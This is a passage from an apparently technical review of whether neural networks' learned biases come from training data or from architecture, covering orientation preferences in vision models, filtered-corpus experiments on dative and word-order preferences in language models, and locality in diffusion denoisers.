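
Efficient coding attributes the match to limited capacity, but these networks don't seem to lack capacity. They have no internal noise when in use, and their hidden layers contain more units than an image has pixels. Benjamin and colleagues propose instead that gradient descent learns common features faster, and that training stops before it has learned the rarer ones equally well.

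The analysis covers linear networks, which multiply their input by weight matrices and have no activation functions. The network's task was to reproduce small black-and-white patches of photographs. The identity matrix solves this task perfectly, because it copies every input exactly, and it is equally sensitive to every feature of the input. Any uneven sensitivity must therefore come from learning.

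The calculation divides the patches into principal components, independent patterns of variation ordered by how much the patches vary along each. Let λᵢ measure the variation along component i, and let σᵢ be the strength with which the network passes that component on. The network's sensitivity to the component is σᵢ². In a network with N layers of weights, gradient descent changes σᵢ at the rate

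dσᵢ/dt = N λᵢ σᵢ^(2(N−1)/N) (1 − σᵢ)

The last factor slows learning to a halt as σᵢ approaches its correct value of 1. The component approaches this value faster when λᵢ is larger. For a single layer that starts from zero, the solution is σᵢ = 1 − e^(−λᵢt). The table shows the sensitivities for two made-up components, one with four times the λ of the other.

| Training time t | Sensitivity, λ = 1 | Sensitivity, λ = 0.25 |
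|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the network is about eight times as sensitive to the more variable component. By t = 20 the difference has almost disappeared, although neither the data nor the architecture has changed.

The theory concerns how much a feature varies, whereas the hue and orientation results concern how often it appears. If a feature is either present or absent and appears with probability p, its variance is p(1 − p). This is close to p when p is small, so variance and frequency are nearly the same for rare features. But a feature present in almost every image has low variance, so the theory doesn't predict high sensitivity to it.

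A network trained on labels might become more sensitive to common angles simply because representing them accurately reduces the error on more training examples. To separate this effect from that of frequency itself, Benjamin and colleagues trained a small nonlinear network to sort striped images into 60 bins by angle. The most common angle appeared three times as often as the rarest. They deleted labels at random, but more often for common angles, until the training set carried the same total information about every angle. The network still became more sensitive to the common ones.

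Gradient descent therefore also shapes the result, alongside the data and the architecture. The photographs determine which angles or hues the network favours, but the learning rule and the length of training help determine how strongly. The data share d calculated earlier applies to one training procedure, and it could shrink if both networks trained for longer. Henderson and Serences found that the orientation preference appears early in training, which fits this account but also fits others.

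It is unclear how far the account extends to large networks. The equation describes linear networks with very small starting weights, and Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that nonlinear networks may behave differently. They also mention that randomness during training, such as the selection of examples in batches, is a possible source of efficient codes. Training the ImageNet networks for much longer would help test the account, because the preference should weaken if unfinished learning is its main cause. It might not vanish, since discriminating common angles more finely may also help the networks predict the labels.

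### A preference that came from a different statistic

Balancing the most obvious statistic in a training set does not always remove the evidence from which a network could learn a prior. In *But Still It Moves*, Rideaux and Welchman (2020) trained a small convolutional network, MotionNet, to estimate the speed and direction of moving images. Each example was six frames in which a patch of a photograph moved in one of eight directions at one of eight speeds. Every combination appeared 1,000 times, so no direction was more common than another.

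MotionNet nevertheless developed more units tuned to horizontal and vertical motion than to diagonal motion. Since the directions were balanced, it would be easy to blame the architecture. Rideaux and Welchman suspected the edges in the still photographs instead. They tested this by training ten networks on each of several sets of images:

| Moving images | Direction favoured by the network's units |
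|---|---|
| Upright photographs | Horizontal and vertical |
| Photographs rotated by 45° | Diagonal |
| Round dots | None |
| Dots stretched horizontally or vertically | Horizontal and vertical |
| Dots stretched diagonally | Diagonal |

The directions of motion were balanced throughout. The preference followed the orientation of the shapes and disappeared with round dots, which have no orientation. This is also evidence against the pixel grid as the main cause, because the grid was still there.

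The grid could also have interfered by blurring motion in some directions more than others. An image that moves exactly one pixel to the right still lines up with the grid, but one that moves the same distance diagonally lands between pixels, so the software has to blend neighbouring values. A network could learn to recognise diagonal motion from the slight blur this causes. Rideaux and Welchman chose speeds that required blending in every direction, which removed this clue.

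MotionNet also had a bias towards slow speeds, although its training data contained all speeds equally often. Rideaux and Welchman attribute this to another regularity of natural images. Within a small window, a faster-moving image varies more in brightness over a few frames, so low contrast becomes evidence of slow motion. A preference for one property can thus come from its correlation with another, and an experimenter who balances only the first in the training data may wrongly conclude that the preference is built into the architecture.

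### Changing the direction of light

The right transformation depends on the statistic. Rotating photographs by 90° would be nearly useless for testing a joint preference for horizontal and vertical edges, because it turns each kind into the other. But it moves overhead light to the side, so it is suitable for testing a preference for overhead lighting.

*Visual Search Asymmetry* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to eccNET, a model of how people search for an object among others. The model receives a picture of the target and a crowded search image, compares their features, and moves a simulated gaze from place to place until it lands on the target. The features come from a version of VGG16 trained only to classify ImageNet photographs. Its pooling windows grow with distance from the point of gaze, so detail decreases away from that point, as it does in human vision.

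People find a shaded disc faster when the discs differ in whether the top or the bottom is bright than when they differ in whether the left or the right is. Gupta and colleagues measured such differences by how much each extra object in the image slows the search. If H is the slowdown in the condition that people find harder and E the slowdown in the easier one, the asymmetry index is

(H − E)/(H + E)

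For example, slowdowns of 30 and 10 milliseconds per object give an index of 0.5. A negative index means the opposite condition is harder for the model. Although Gupta and colleagues never trained eccNET to search, it showed the same asymmetry as humans for shaded discs and for four of the five other tasks they tried.

They then trained its visual network from scratch on ImageNet photographs rotated by 90°. The asymmetry for shaded discs reversed, with about the same difference in search time between the two conditions. The rotated network classified 66.7% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 72% for the original, so it had still learned useful features. This is strong evidence that the training images determined the direction of the asymmetry.

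The result of training eccNET on handwritten digits instead of photographs is harder to interpret. This version had no asymmetry for shaded discs, but it also took far longer to find the target. The digits lack the usual lighting, but they also lack most of what makes photographs useful for learning visual features. A network with poor features might have little asymmetry in any task, and this version's average asymmetry over the six tasks did fall. Rotation changes much less about the data, so its effect is easier to attribute to one statistic.

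The additive calculation can miss an architecture's effect on the strength of a learned preference, because it gives the architecture no share of a preference that reverses without changing size. Suppose the learned preference is d and the architecture multiplies it by a factor g. Training on upright photographs then gives gd and training on rotated ones gives −gd, so the architecture's share comes out as zero however large g is. There is some sign of such an effect in eccNET, whose average asymmetry over the six tasks fell when Gupta and colleagues replaced its gaze-dependent pooling with ordinary pooling. Retraining this version on rotated photographs would show whether gaze-dependent pooling also strengthens the reversed asymmetry.

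Researchers can run the same kind of test on animals to check whether an apparent preference comes from the test pictures. In *Mice use robust and common strategies to discriminate natural scenes*, Yu, Hira and colleagues (2018) trained mice to pick out one photograph from others. A simple model of the visual cortex predicted the mice's success well with near-vertical filters and poorly with horizontal ones, which could have reflected a bias in the mouse visual system. When they trained four new mice on the same photographs rotated by 90°, the filters that best predicted success rotated too, which showed that the apparent bias had come from the images.

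### What remains open for vision transformers

The square patches of a vision transformer also form a rectangular grid. Benjamin and colleagues found the usual sensitivity to horizontal and vertical edges in their transformer, but they did not retrain it on rotated photographs because of the cost. The rotation results for convolutional networks make it likely that transformers also learn the preference, but they do not measure the effect of the patches.

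More recent work has mostly added correlations. Bahador (2025), in *Vision Transformers Exhibit Human-Like Biases*, adapted a pretrained vision transformer to estimate the angle of a line and found the smallest errors at 180° (horizontal). Bahador attributes the biases mainly to pretraining and the architecture, but the experiment included no pretraining on rotated images, which could have separated the two. The way the experiment coded angles may also explain the result. It mapped 0° to 360° onto a scale from −1 to 1, which puts 180° in the middle. A model that predicts values near the middle when uncertain would make its smallest errors there, even with no preference for horizontal lines.

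*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested commercial models on eye charts in which the letter E points in different directions. The models read the ordinary, right-facing E accurately, and their errors were concentrated on a single direction. The paper partly attributes this to the excess of horizontal and vertical edges in natural images. That excess can't explain a preference for right over left, because an E and its mirror image contain the same number of horizontal and vertical strokes. The frequency of the normal E in printed text seems a better explanation, and training a model on mirrored text would test it.

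Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, compared vision transformers more broadly, using striped patterns at 36 angles. They included models trained with five kinds of objective, such as matching images to text or filling in hidden patches. They also followed one model through training and compared it with an untrained version. Training increased the number of units tuned to a particular angle in the early and middle layers and reduced it in the deep ones. Mohan and colleagues conclude that the training objective affects this tuning more than the data or the architecture does.

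Mohan and colleagues measure how many units respond to a particular angle, and how sharply. A network could have many such units spread evenly over all angles, with no preference for horizontal or vertical, so the conclusion about objectives may not apply to that preference. They also fit a preferred angle to each tuned unit, and counting how many of these angles lie near horizontal and vertical would take little extra work. Finding out where any excess came from would still require training a vision transformer on rotated photographs.

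## Removing or reversing the evidence in a text corpus

The evidence for a preference about word order lies in particular sentences, so researchers have to find those sentences before they can change them. Images are simpler to work with, because rotating every photograph in a training set changes the evidence about edges all at once. In controlled rearing, also called filtered corpus training, researchers remove, balance or reverse the sentences they have found, train a language model from scratch on the result, and compare it with a model trained on the original text.

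Direct evidence for a preference is examples of the construction in question, and indirect evidence is other sentences that share something with it. Filtering out the direct evidence leaves the indirect evidence, so a model that still shows the preference after training on the filtered corpus may have learned it from the data.

### "Gave her the book" or "gave the book to her"

English has two forms for describing a transfer, called datives. The double-object form puts the recipient first ("gave her the book"), and the prepositional form puts the thing given, the theme, first ("gave the book to her"). People tend to choose the form that puts the shorter phrase first.

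In *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) studied where small language models get the same preference. They used about 88 million words from BabyLM, a collection of English text meant to be closer in size to what a person might encounter. Their version of the OPT-125M architecture, a 12-layer transformer, had about 110 million weights. They trained it three times on each corpus, with different seeds.

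For the test, they took 2,000 datives from text outside the training set and wrote each one in the other form as well. A model's score for a pair is

S = log P(double object)/n₁ − log P(prepositional)/n₂

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two sentences. Dividing by length compensates for the extra "to" or "for". A positive score means that the model prefers the double-object form.

If a model prefers to put short phrases first, S should fall as the recipient gets longer relative to the theme. Yao and colleagues therefore fitted a regression of S on

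L = log(recipient length) − log(theme length)

and on whether the recipient and theme were living things. The slope on L measures the length preference, and a more negative slope means a stronger preference for short phrases first. With the original corpus, the slope was −0.174. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the recipient's length lowers S by about 0.12 per token. Over a sentence of ten tokens, that makes the double-object form roughly three times less likely relative to the prepositional one.

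### Balancing, reversing and removing the datives

The original corpus contained 66,822 datives of each form. Yao and colleagues changed them in several ways:

- In the balanced corpus, every dative also appeared in its other form, so length no longer predicted the order.
- In the reversed corpus, the other form replaced every dative, so longer phrases tended to come first.
- In one further corpus they deleted all datives, and in another they also deleted similar sentences in which two phrases follow the verb, such as "Jack sprayed the paint on the wall".

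| Training corpus | Slope on length | Correlation between S and L |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.174 | −0.43 |
| Datives balanced | −0.081 | −0.33 |
| Datives reversed | −0.012 | 0.03 |
| Datives removed | −0.048 | −0.24 |
| Datives and similar sentences removed | −0.056 | −0.22 |

The slopes draw on all three seeds, while each correlation comes from the best of the three models. Every slope except the one for reversed datives differs significantly from zero.

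It is hard to say how much of the preference survived deletion, because two measures of it differ. Removing the datives left 28% of the original slope, which measures how strongly length affects the score, but 56% of the original correlation, which measures how consistently it does.

The reversed corpus is more informative. If the datives were the only source of the preference, reversing them should have produced a slope of about +0.17. The preference almost disappeared instead, which suggests that something else was still favouring short phrases. The additive calculation used for rotated photographs gives a rough split. Let d be the contribution of the datives and r the contribution of everything else. Then

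d + r = −0.174 and −d + r = −0.012

so d = −0.081 and r = −0.093. The balanced corpus provides a check, because its datives should contribute nothing and leave only r. Its measured slope of −0.081 is fairly close to −0.093. On these figures, about half of the preference comes from outside the datives. A joint regression that Yao and colleagues ran on all their models puts this share nearer 40%.

The slope after deletion, −0.048, is weaker than this calculation predicts. A model trained on almost no datives may be worse at predicting datives of any kind, which would flatten the slope. Deletion may therefore understate how much the rest of the corpus contributes.

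People also tend to mention living things before objects. The model trained on the original corpus had no significant overall preference for this order, because the effect differed between verbs. The model trained without datives had similar but somewhat weaker differences between verbs.

### Reordering all the other sentences

A preference that appears without any direct evidence may still be learned, because r includes the effects of both the architecture and the indirect evidence. English has plenty of indirect evidence. In the most heavily filtered corpus, excluding sentences too simple to reorder, 53% of sentences already had all their phrases in short-first order, and 16% had them all in long-first order.

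Yao and colleagues therefore changed the indirect evidence too. They took the corpus without datives or similar sentences, used a parser to find which phrases depend on which word, and sorted each word's dependent phrases by length. Their example, "He uses a fork to eat the green melon from the shop", is already in short-first order and becomes "from the shop the melon green eat to uses a fork he" in long-first order.

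Another corpus put long phrases first and placed each head, the word that the others depend on, after its dependents, somewhat as Japanese does. A control corpus used either short-first or long-first order, picked at random for each head.

| Order of phrases in all sentences | Slope on length |
|---|---|
| Short first | −0.064 |
| Random | −0.017 |
| Long first | 0.010 |
| Long first, heads last | 0.055 |

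The slope for the short-first corpus was close to the −0.056 measured before reordering, so rewriting the sentences did not by itself remove the preference. No significant preference remained with random order, and the preference significantly reversed when long phrases came first and heads came last.

The models trained without datives had therefore learned at least part of their preference from other sentences, although the deletion experiment alone could have suggested that the architecture imposed that part. The long-first models had a weaker short-first preference than the random-order models. Poor learning in general doesn't explain this, because the long-first models predicted their own kind of text better than the random-order models did.

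### Examples that the filter missed

Deletion is convincing only if the filter finds nearly all the direct evidence. Yao and colleagues used a deliberately broad definition of a dative, which also caught phrases such as "burning it to the ground". They read 4,000 sentences that the filter had classified as non-dative and found one dative. At that rate, the filter missed an estimated 2,250 datives in about 9 million such sentences.

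To offset these, they added 2,250 datives in the reversed order to the balanced corpus and to both corpora with deletions. They also kept the number of datives almost constant across the corpora meant to include them. Counting the estimated misses and the added counterexamples, the original corpus had 135,894 datives and the balanced one had 135,900, so a difference between the models trained on them is unlikely to come from the number of datives in their training data.

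Yao and colleagues call 2,250 a conservative upper bound on the number of missed datives, but they base it on a single miss in 4,000 examples. That result is compatible with a true rate more than five times as high, or about 12,500 missed datives, which is more than the added counterexamples would have cancelled. A little of the shift in the reordering experiment may also come from direct evidence, because any missed datives changed order along with everything else.

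### Learning a rare construction from common ones

In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) used controlled rearing to find out which sentences provide indirect evidence. They studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", which occurred only 2,448 times in a 100-million-word corpus. A model passed a test item if it scored the correct phrase above four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days". Models trained on the full corpus passed 70% of the items, and models trained without any detected examples still passed 47%. Misra and Mahowald give the chance level as 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. If each of the five phrases were equally likely to score highest, chance would be 20%, still far below 47%.

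Misra and Mahowald then removed sentences that treat a plural quantity as a single unit, such as "a few days" or "five miles is a long way to go". Models trained without these sentences gave the rare construction clearly lower scores. Removing a larger number of unrelated sentences had less effect. The researchers replaced the deleted text by repeating other text, so every model was trained on the same number of tokens.

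They also checked for leakage differently from Yao and colleagues. They assumed that their filter had missed 300 examples and, in a separate corpus, scrambled the word order of 300 known examples. The models did hardly any better on the scrambled order than before, so 300 missed examples probably could not explain the 47%.

This method requires guessing which sentences matter. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead used influence functions, which estimate how a model's preference would change if a training sentence counted for more. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that their filter had not classified as direct evidence. After retraining, accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. They did not check by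 hand how much direct evidence the filter had missed, so removing that evidence may account for some of the drop.

Indirect evidence is not always enough. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens with and without direct evidence for four phenomena. With the larger training sets, removing the direct evidence lowered accuracy on three of them to around chance or below. For words like "anymore", which normally need a negation, accuracy fell from 86% to 54%, where chance is 50%. Removal had much less effect on the fourth phenomenon, the difference between "there are few cars" and "there are all cars", but they suspect that their filter missed some examples. They chose phenomena likely to depend on specific examples, which may explain the large drops in accuracy. They also used only one seed.

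### Evidence that works in the opposite direction

Researchers can misjudge which direction the evidence favours. Children sometimes say things like "Tom laughed me". According to one theory, they stop because they hear "Tom made me laugh" where "Tom laughed me" would also fit. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (Wang, Shi and Misra, 2026) tested this theory on models trained on 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers.

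For each of six verbs, Wang and colleagues removed sentences of the "made me laugh" type from one corpus and an equal number of the verb's other uses from another. The theory predicts that models trained on the first corpus will assign "laughed me" a higher probability than models trained on the second. For most of the verbs, the models assigned it a lower probability. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate the two patterns from verbs such as "boil", which allow both "boiled the water" and "made the water boil". Sentences like "made me laugh" would then make "laughed me" more likely, contrary to the theory. When the researchers removed the "made me laugh" pattern for all verbs at once, the effect was closer to the prediction, though generally weak.

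They also warn against measuring such effects by the difference in score between two constructions when the experiment has removed examples of one of them, since the difference may change only because the removed construction has become less likely. The dative study also uses a difference, but it measures the slope of that difference against length. If one form became equally less likely in every test sentence, the slope would stay the same.

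### The order of modifiers

English speakers say "two fluffy dogs" rather than "fluffy two dogs". In *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) found that models can learn this kind of preference without direct examples. The researchers took a 100-million-token Wikipedia corpus and rewrote phrases in which a noun had more than one type of modifier (a demonstrative such as "these", a numeral or an adjective), so that each noun kept only one. "These two dogs", for example, would become "these dogs" in one copy of the sentence and "two dogs" in another.

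The researchers trained transformers of three sizes, with five seeds each, and tested them on 150 pairs of phrases. The models preferred the usual order in 76% of pairs at 52 million weights, 73% at 110 million and 70% at 350 million. The preference was strongest for phrases that combined a demonstrative with a numeral, at 94% in the two smaller models.

The preference might come from adjectives having closer ties to particular nouns than numerals or demonstratives do, which could lead a model to place them nearer the noun. But the strength of these ties predicted the models' choices only 52–54% of the time. The preference might also come from the article "the", which the filter did not count as a modifier. Phrases like "the two dogs" could therefore stay in the corpus, and a model might treat "these" like "the". That would also predict a strong preference for "these fluffy dogs" over "fluffy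 these dogs", but the preference was weakest for demonstratives with adjectives. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld did not reverse any of the remaining evidence, so their result doesn't show how much of the preference comes from the text and how much from the transformer's design.

How language models order two adjectives, as in "large wooden box", depends heavily on direct evidence. *Black Big Boxes* (Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues, 2024) counted how often adjective pairs occurred in each order in the training text of the Pythia language models. These counts alone predicted the natural order in 86.8% of test phrases, compared with 91.7% for the largest model when given the rest of the sentence. Partway through training, models were right on up to about 85% of the pairs that had not yet appeared in their training data.

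By then the models had seen many other pairs of adjectives, so this result doesn't show that they could learn the order from single adjectives. Jumelet and colleagues suggest testing this by removing every sentence with a double adjective. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld's experiment doesn't settle the question, because their filter treated a run of adjectives as one modifier.

### "Impossible" languages

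Some researchers rewrite a corpus using rules that no human language follows, such as reversing every sentence from its fourth token onwards. If a network learns the rewritten corpus as easily as the original, its architecture probably does little to favor the structure of natural language.

Results so far conflict. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), a small GPT-2 model reached a final error of 0.83 on natural language and 1.81 on a reversed version, but with only one training run each. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) extended such tests from English to eight more languages and concluded that models fail to distinguish possible from impossible languages. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports that larger models can learn impossible languages and are less sensitive to structure, so a preference found in a small model may weaken as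 models get larger.

A difference in learning could also come from the rewritten text. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that the impossible languages that are hard to learn are more complex or more random. Researchers can avoid adding randomness by using a reversible rule, since a perfect predictor would then give each rewritten sentence the same probability as the original. The new language might still require harder computation to predict.

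### Side effects of rewriting, and small models

Rewriting a corpus can change more than the researchers intend. Pronouns are short, so sorting phrases by length also tends to move pronouns. Yao and colleagues recorded which recipients and themes were pronouns but did not include this in their regression, so part of the short-first preference may be a preference for putting pronouns first. Their last corpus changed the position of heads as well as the order of phrases. The models trained on it were tested on ordinary English datives, which were quite unlike their training text. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld replaced 148,367 sentences with 664,272 partial copies, which made the corpus more repetitive.

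The models in most of these studies are also very small by current standards, because every change to the corpus requires training new ones. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld trained models of three sizes, but the largest predicted new text slightly worse than the smallest, so we can learn little about scale from comparing them.

Each controlled-rearing study here also used a single type of transformer. These studies show that changing the text can change a preference, but not whether another architecture would learn the same preference from the same indirect evidence. In the dative study, the transformer had no significant preference after random reordering. This is evidence against a strong built-in preference, but a weak one remains possible because the study used only three seeds and found a slope of −0.017.

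## Comparing the network with a predictor built from the data alone

Researchers can sometimes calculate from the training set what a good predictor would do, without training a network. If this reference predictor shows the same preference as the trained network, the data and the predictor's few assumptions are together enough to produce that preference. As with natural scene statistics, though, a match alone doesn't prove where the network's preference came from.

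Such predictors are central to a current dispute about diffusion models, a class of image generators that includes Stable Diffusion. A diffusion model generates a picture by removing noise in steps. Its estimate of a pixel's colour depends mostly on nearby pixels, a property called locality. Convolution could explain this, because each convolutional layer combines neighbouring pixels. But neighbouring pixels in photographs also tend to have similar colours, so a network of any design might learn to rely on them.

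### Why a perfect denoiser only copies

To train a diffusion model, developers mix a training image x₀ with random noise ε:

x = √α·x₀ + √(1 − α)·ε

The image is almost clean when α is close to 1 and almost pure noise when α is close to 0. The network receives x and the noise level, and training minimises the squared error of its estimate of x₀. To generate an image, developers start from pure noise and apply the network repeatedly, lowering the noise level each time.

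For a finite training set, there is an exact formula for the estimate with the lowest possible error. It is an average of all the training images xᵢ, with weights

wᵢ ∝ exp(−‖x − √α·xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

where σ² = 1 − α is the variance of the noise. Suppose there are two training images, and the squared distances from the noisy image are 2.0 and 2.2. At σ² = 1 the weights are about 52% and 48%, but at σ² = 0.01 the closer image gets more than 99.99%. As the noise falls, the average collapses onto a single training image, and the process ends with an exact copy of it.

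A diffusion model that generates new pictures must therefore fall short of its training objective. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2025) investigate which limits on a network make it fall short in a useful way.

### Locality and equivariance as limits on the network

They proposed two limits, locality and translation equivariance. Locality means that the estimate for a pixel depends only on a patch of the image around it. Translation equivariance means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, so a patch has the same effect wherever it appears. Convolution imposes both because it applies narrow filters with the same weights at every position.

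Kamb and Ganguli then derived the best denoiser that obeys these limits. It resembles the perfect denoiser but works with patches instead of whole images. For each pixel, it compares the surrounding patch with every patch of that size in the training images and averages the central pixels of those patches, giving the closest matches the most weight. As the noise falls, each pixel approaches the value of the central pixel in one training patch. Distant parts of the picture can match patches from different training images, so the result is a new image made from pieces of old ones.

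The novelty comes from locality, which by itself lets the predictor combine pieces of different training images, though each piece has to stay in its original position. With equivariance alone, the predictor could produce only shifted copies of the training images.

Their simplest example uses a training set of one black image and one white image, with patches of 3 × 3 pixels. The perfect denoiser can generate only those two images, but the local one can generate any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of its own patch. The number of such pictures grows exponentially with image size.

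To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to the predictor and to a trained network and compared the resulting images. They measured agreement with r², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and can fall below 0 for a very bad one. They used two convolutional designs, a ResNet and a U-Net, which shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it. The training sets were handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, the small photographs of CIFAR10, and the celebrity faces of CelebA. The median r² was between 0.89 and 0.96 with the better version of the predictor in each case.

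The predictor reproduced some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Near the end of the process, its patches are less than about 5 pixels wide, so a patch on one leg contains no information about how many other legs there are. The theory also partly predicted the outputs of a U-Net with attention layers, which can relate distant parts of an image. Its median r² for that network was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the perfect denoiser.

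These results are strong evidence that the convolutional networks behave as if they obeyed the two limits, but weaker evidence that convolution is the reason. Kamb and Ganguli chose the predictor's patch size for each noise level by calibrating the predictor on the trained networks. The patches shrank as the noise fell, although a network has the same connections at every noise level. The ResNet's design limited its patches to 17 × 17 pixels of a 32 × 32 image, but the U-Net's design allowed it to use the whole image. In the slides for a July 2025 talk, Kamb and Ganguli mention an "emergent locality bias" in addition to the built-in one.

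Equivariance also depended partly on the data. On faces, the U-Net was best fitted by a predictor that used only training patches from the same position, but on the other three datasets the equivariant version fitted better. Kamb and Ganguli suggest that the U-Net learned to use position on faces because eyes and mouths appear in similar places in every picture. The U-Net can infer a pixel's position from the image borders, which the ResNet cannot do near the centre.

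### A linear denoiser calculated from the covariance

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, replied that the training images determine the locality. Their reference predictor is the best linear denoiser, which multiplies the noisy pixels by fixed weights and adds them up. For images with a mean of zero and added noise of variance σ², the best weights are

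W = Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹

This is the Wiener filter, a standard tool in signal processing. The covariance matrix Σ measures how strongly each pair of pixels varies together across the training images, and I is the identity matrix. Each row of W contains the weights for estimating one pixel.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, each with variance 1, and the noise variance is also 1. If the correlation between the pixels is 0.8, the filter multiplies a pixel's own noisy value by about 0.40 and its neighbour's by about 0.24. If the correlation is 0, the weights are 0.5 and 0. The formula contains no distances, so the neighbour gets a nonzero weight only because the two pixels are correlated in the data. In varied photographs, correlation is high between nearby pixels and falls with distance, so the filter is local.

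The same formula explains why the patches shrink. With the correlation kept at 0.8, the weights change with the noise as follows:

| Noise variance | Weight on the pixel itself | Weight on its neighbour | Neighbour's weight relative to the pixel's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 77% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 59% |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 17% |

When the noise is strong, a pixel's own value is unreliable and its neighbour is nearly as useful, but the pixel's own value is almost enough when the noise is weak.

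Equivalently, the filter multiplies each principal component of the images by λ/(λ + σ²), where λ is the component's variance and σ² is the noise variance. The lower a component's variance, the more the filter shrinks it. In the two-pixel example, the brightness that the pixels share has a variance of 1.8 and their difference has a variance of 0.2. At a noise variance of 1, the filter keeps 64% of the shared brightness and 17% of the difference.

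Trained networks behave similarly on images they have not seen. When Lukoianov and colleagues added noise to CIFAR10 test images, a trained network kept most of the images' coarse structure in a single denoising step. At low noise, the perfect denoiser instead replaced each test image with the closest training image.

They then mapped how much each input pixel affects the network's estimate for one output pixel. On CIFAR10, the maps for a U-Net and a diffusion transformer looked similar, and both resembled the Wiener filter's weights. The transformer's attention can relate any two patches of an image, so convolution can't be the source of its locality.

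For CelebA-HQ, whose faces all have the same size and position, the maps instead extended to distant but correlated parts of the face, for example from one eye to the other. Their shape also depended on which output pixel was chosen. The network was still a U-Net, so its convolutional layers did not force the maps to be compact.

### Adding a faint letter to the training images

These comparisons are correlational, but Lukoianov and colleagues also changed the data. They added a letter W to every CIFAR10 image, in the same place but in a random colour that differed from image to image. The colours averaged to zero, so the average image stayed the same, but the pixels within the letter now varied together, even those far apart.

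After a new U-Net was trained on the edited images, a W appeared in its sensitivity map once the noise was weak enough compared with the added pattern. This happened at both strengths tested, 0.1 and 0.5.

Even a faint letter can have this effect because its variance adds up over all its pixels. If the letter covered 100 pixels, an edit of strength 0.1 would add a variance of about 0.003 to each pixel in each colour channel, but about 0.33 to the pattern as a whole. The Wiener filter would keep half of the pattern when the noise variance was also 0.33.

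This part of the network's behaviour therefore comes from the data, but it also required an architecture that could use distant pixels. Kamb and Ganguli's ResNet was limited to a window of 17 × 17 pixels, so it could not relate the two ends of a letter wider than that in a single step.

The edit added long-range correlations but left the short-range ones in place, so it doesn't rule out a built-in preference for nearby pixels. A harder test would shuffle the pixels of every training image in the same way. Correlated pixels would then usually be far apart, and the Wiener filter would adapt to this perfectly. If a U-Net relied on nearby pixels more than the filter did, that would be evidence that convolution was partly responsible.

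### How closely each predictor fits

Lukoianov and colleagues also combined the two approaches. They kept the idea of matching parts of images but calculated from the Wiener filter which pixels to compare. For each output pixel, they used every input pixel whose weight was at least 2% of the largest weight. They compared this predictor with several others, including one by Niedoba and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, who had suggested that networks denoise locally because local operations approximate the training objective well. The first version of Lukoianov and colleagues' paper reports these average values of r² against a trained U-Net:

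| Predictor | CIFAR10 | Aligned faces | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect denoiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Kamb and Ganguli | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Niedoba and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| A second U-Net with a different seed | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The Wiener filter did better than Kamb and Ganguli's predictor on all three datasets, although it uses no patches and no measurements of a trained network. This supports the view that the data's covariance explains much of what these networks do.

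The ranking is less certain than it looks. Kamb and Ganguli's predictor had a median r² of about 0.9 in their own tests on digits and CIFAR10. Lukoianov and colleagues used different U-Nets, averages instead of medians, and their own implementation of the predictor. The formula they give for it also omits the correction for image borders, which Kamb and Ganguli found important for digits. The r² of Lukoianov and colleagues' own predictor depends on the 2% threshold, and ranged from 0.40 to 0.77 when they varied it in a separate test on CIFAR10.

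The last row of the table shows that two U-Nets with different seeds agreed far more closely with each other than any predictor agreed with the first one. On digits, the second network reached 0.97 and the best predictor 0.49. Much of what the networks do is therefore reproducible but missing from the predictors. It could come from statistics beyond the covariance, as Lukoianov and colleagues suggest, or from the architecture and training that the two networks share.

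### A linear predictor also contains an assumption

The Wiener filter involves no network, but it assumes that the denoiser is linear. This assumption matters because the perfect denoiser, which also depends only on the training images, is not local in the same way. Lukoianov and colleagues also mapped the perfect denoiser's sensitivity and found that it resembled that of trained networks only when the noise was strong. The two sensitivities diverged at intermediate noise levels, and the perfect denoiser's became extremely large at low noise.

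The same images therefore lead to local behaviour under one assumption and to copying without it. Trained networks are closer to the linear filter than to the perfect denoiser. Since both predictors come from the same training images, what keeps the networks closer to the filter must be their design or the way they are trained.

One possible reply is that a good network approximates the best denoiser for all images of a certain kind, not just for its training sample. *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (2026) gives a condition under which such a denoiser can be local. The condition is stated in terms of conditional mutual information, which is low when distant pixels add little to what a pixel's surroundings already reveal about it. It depends on the images and the noise level, not on the network. It could therefore explain why local denoising works well, but not why a network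 trained on a finite sample would avoid copying that sample.

### The same faces with different networks

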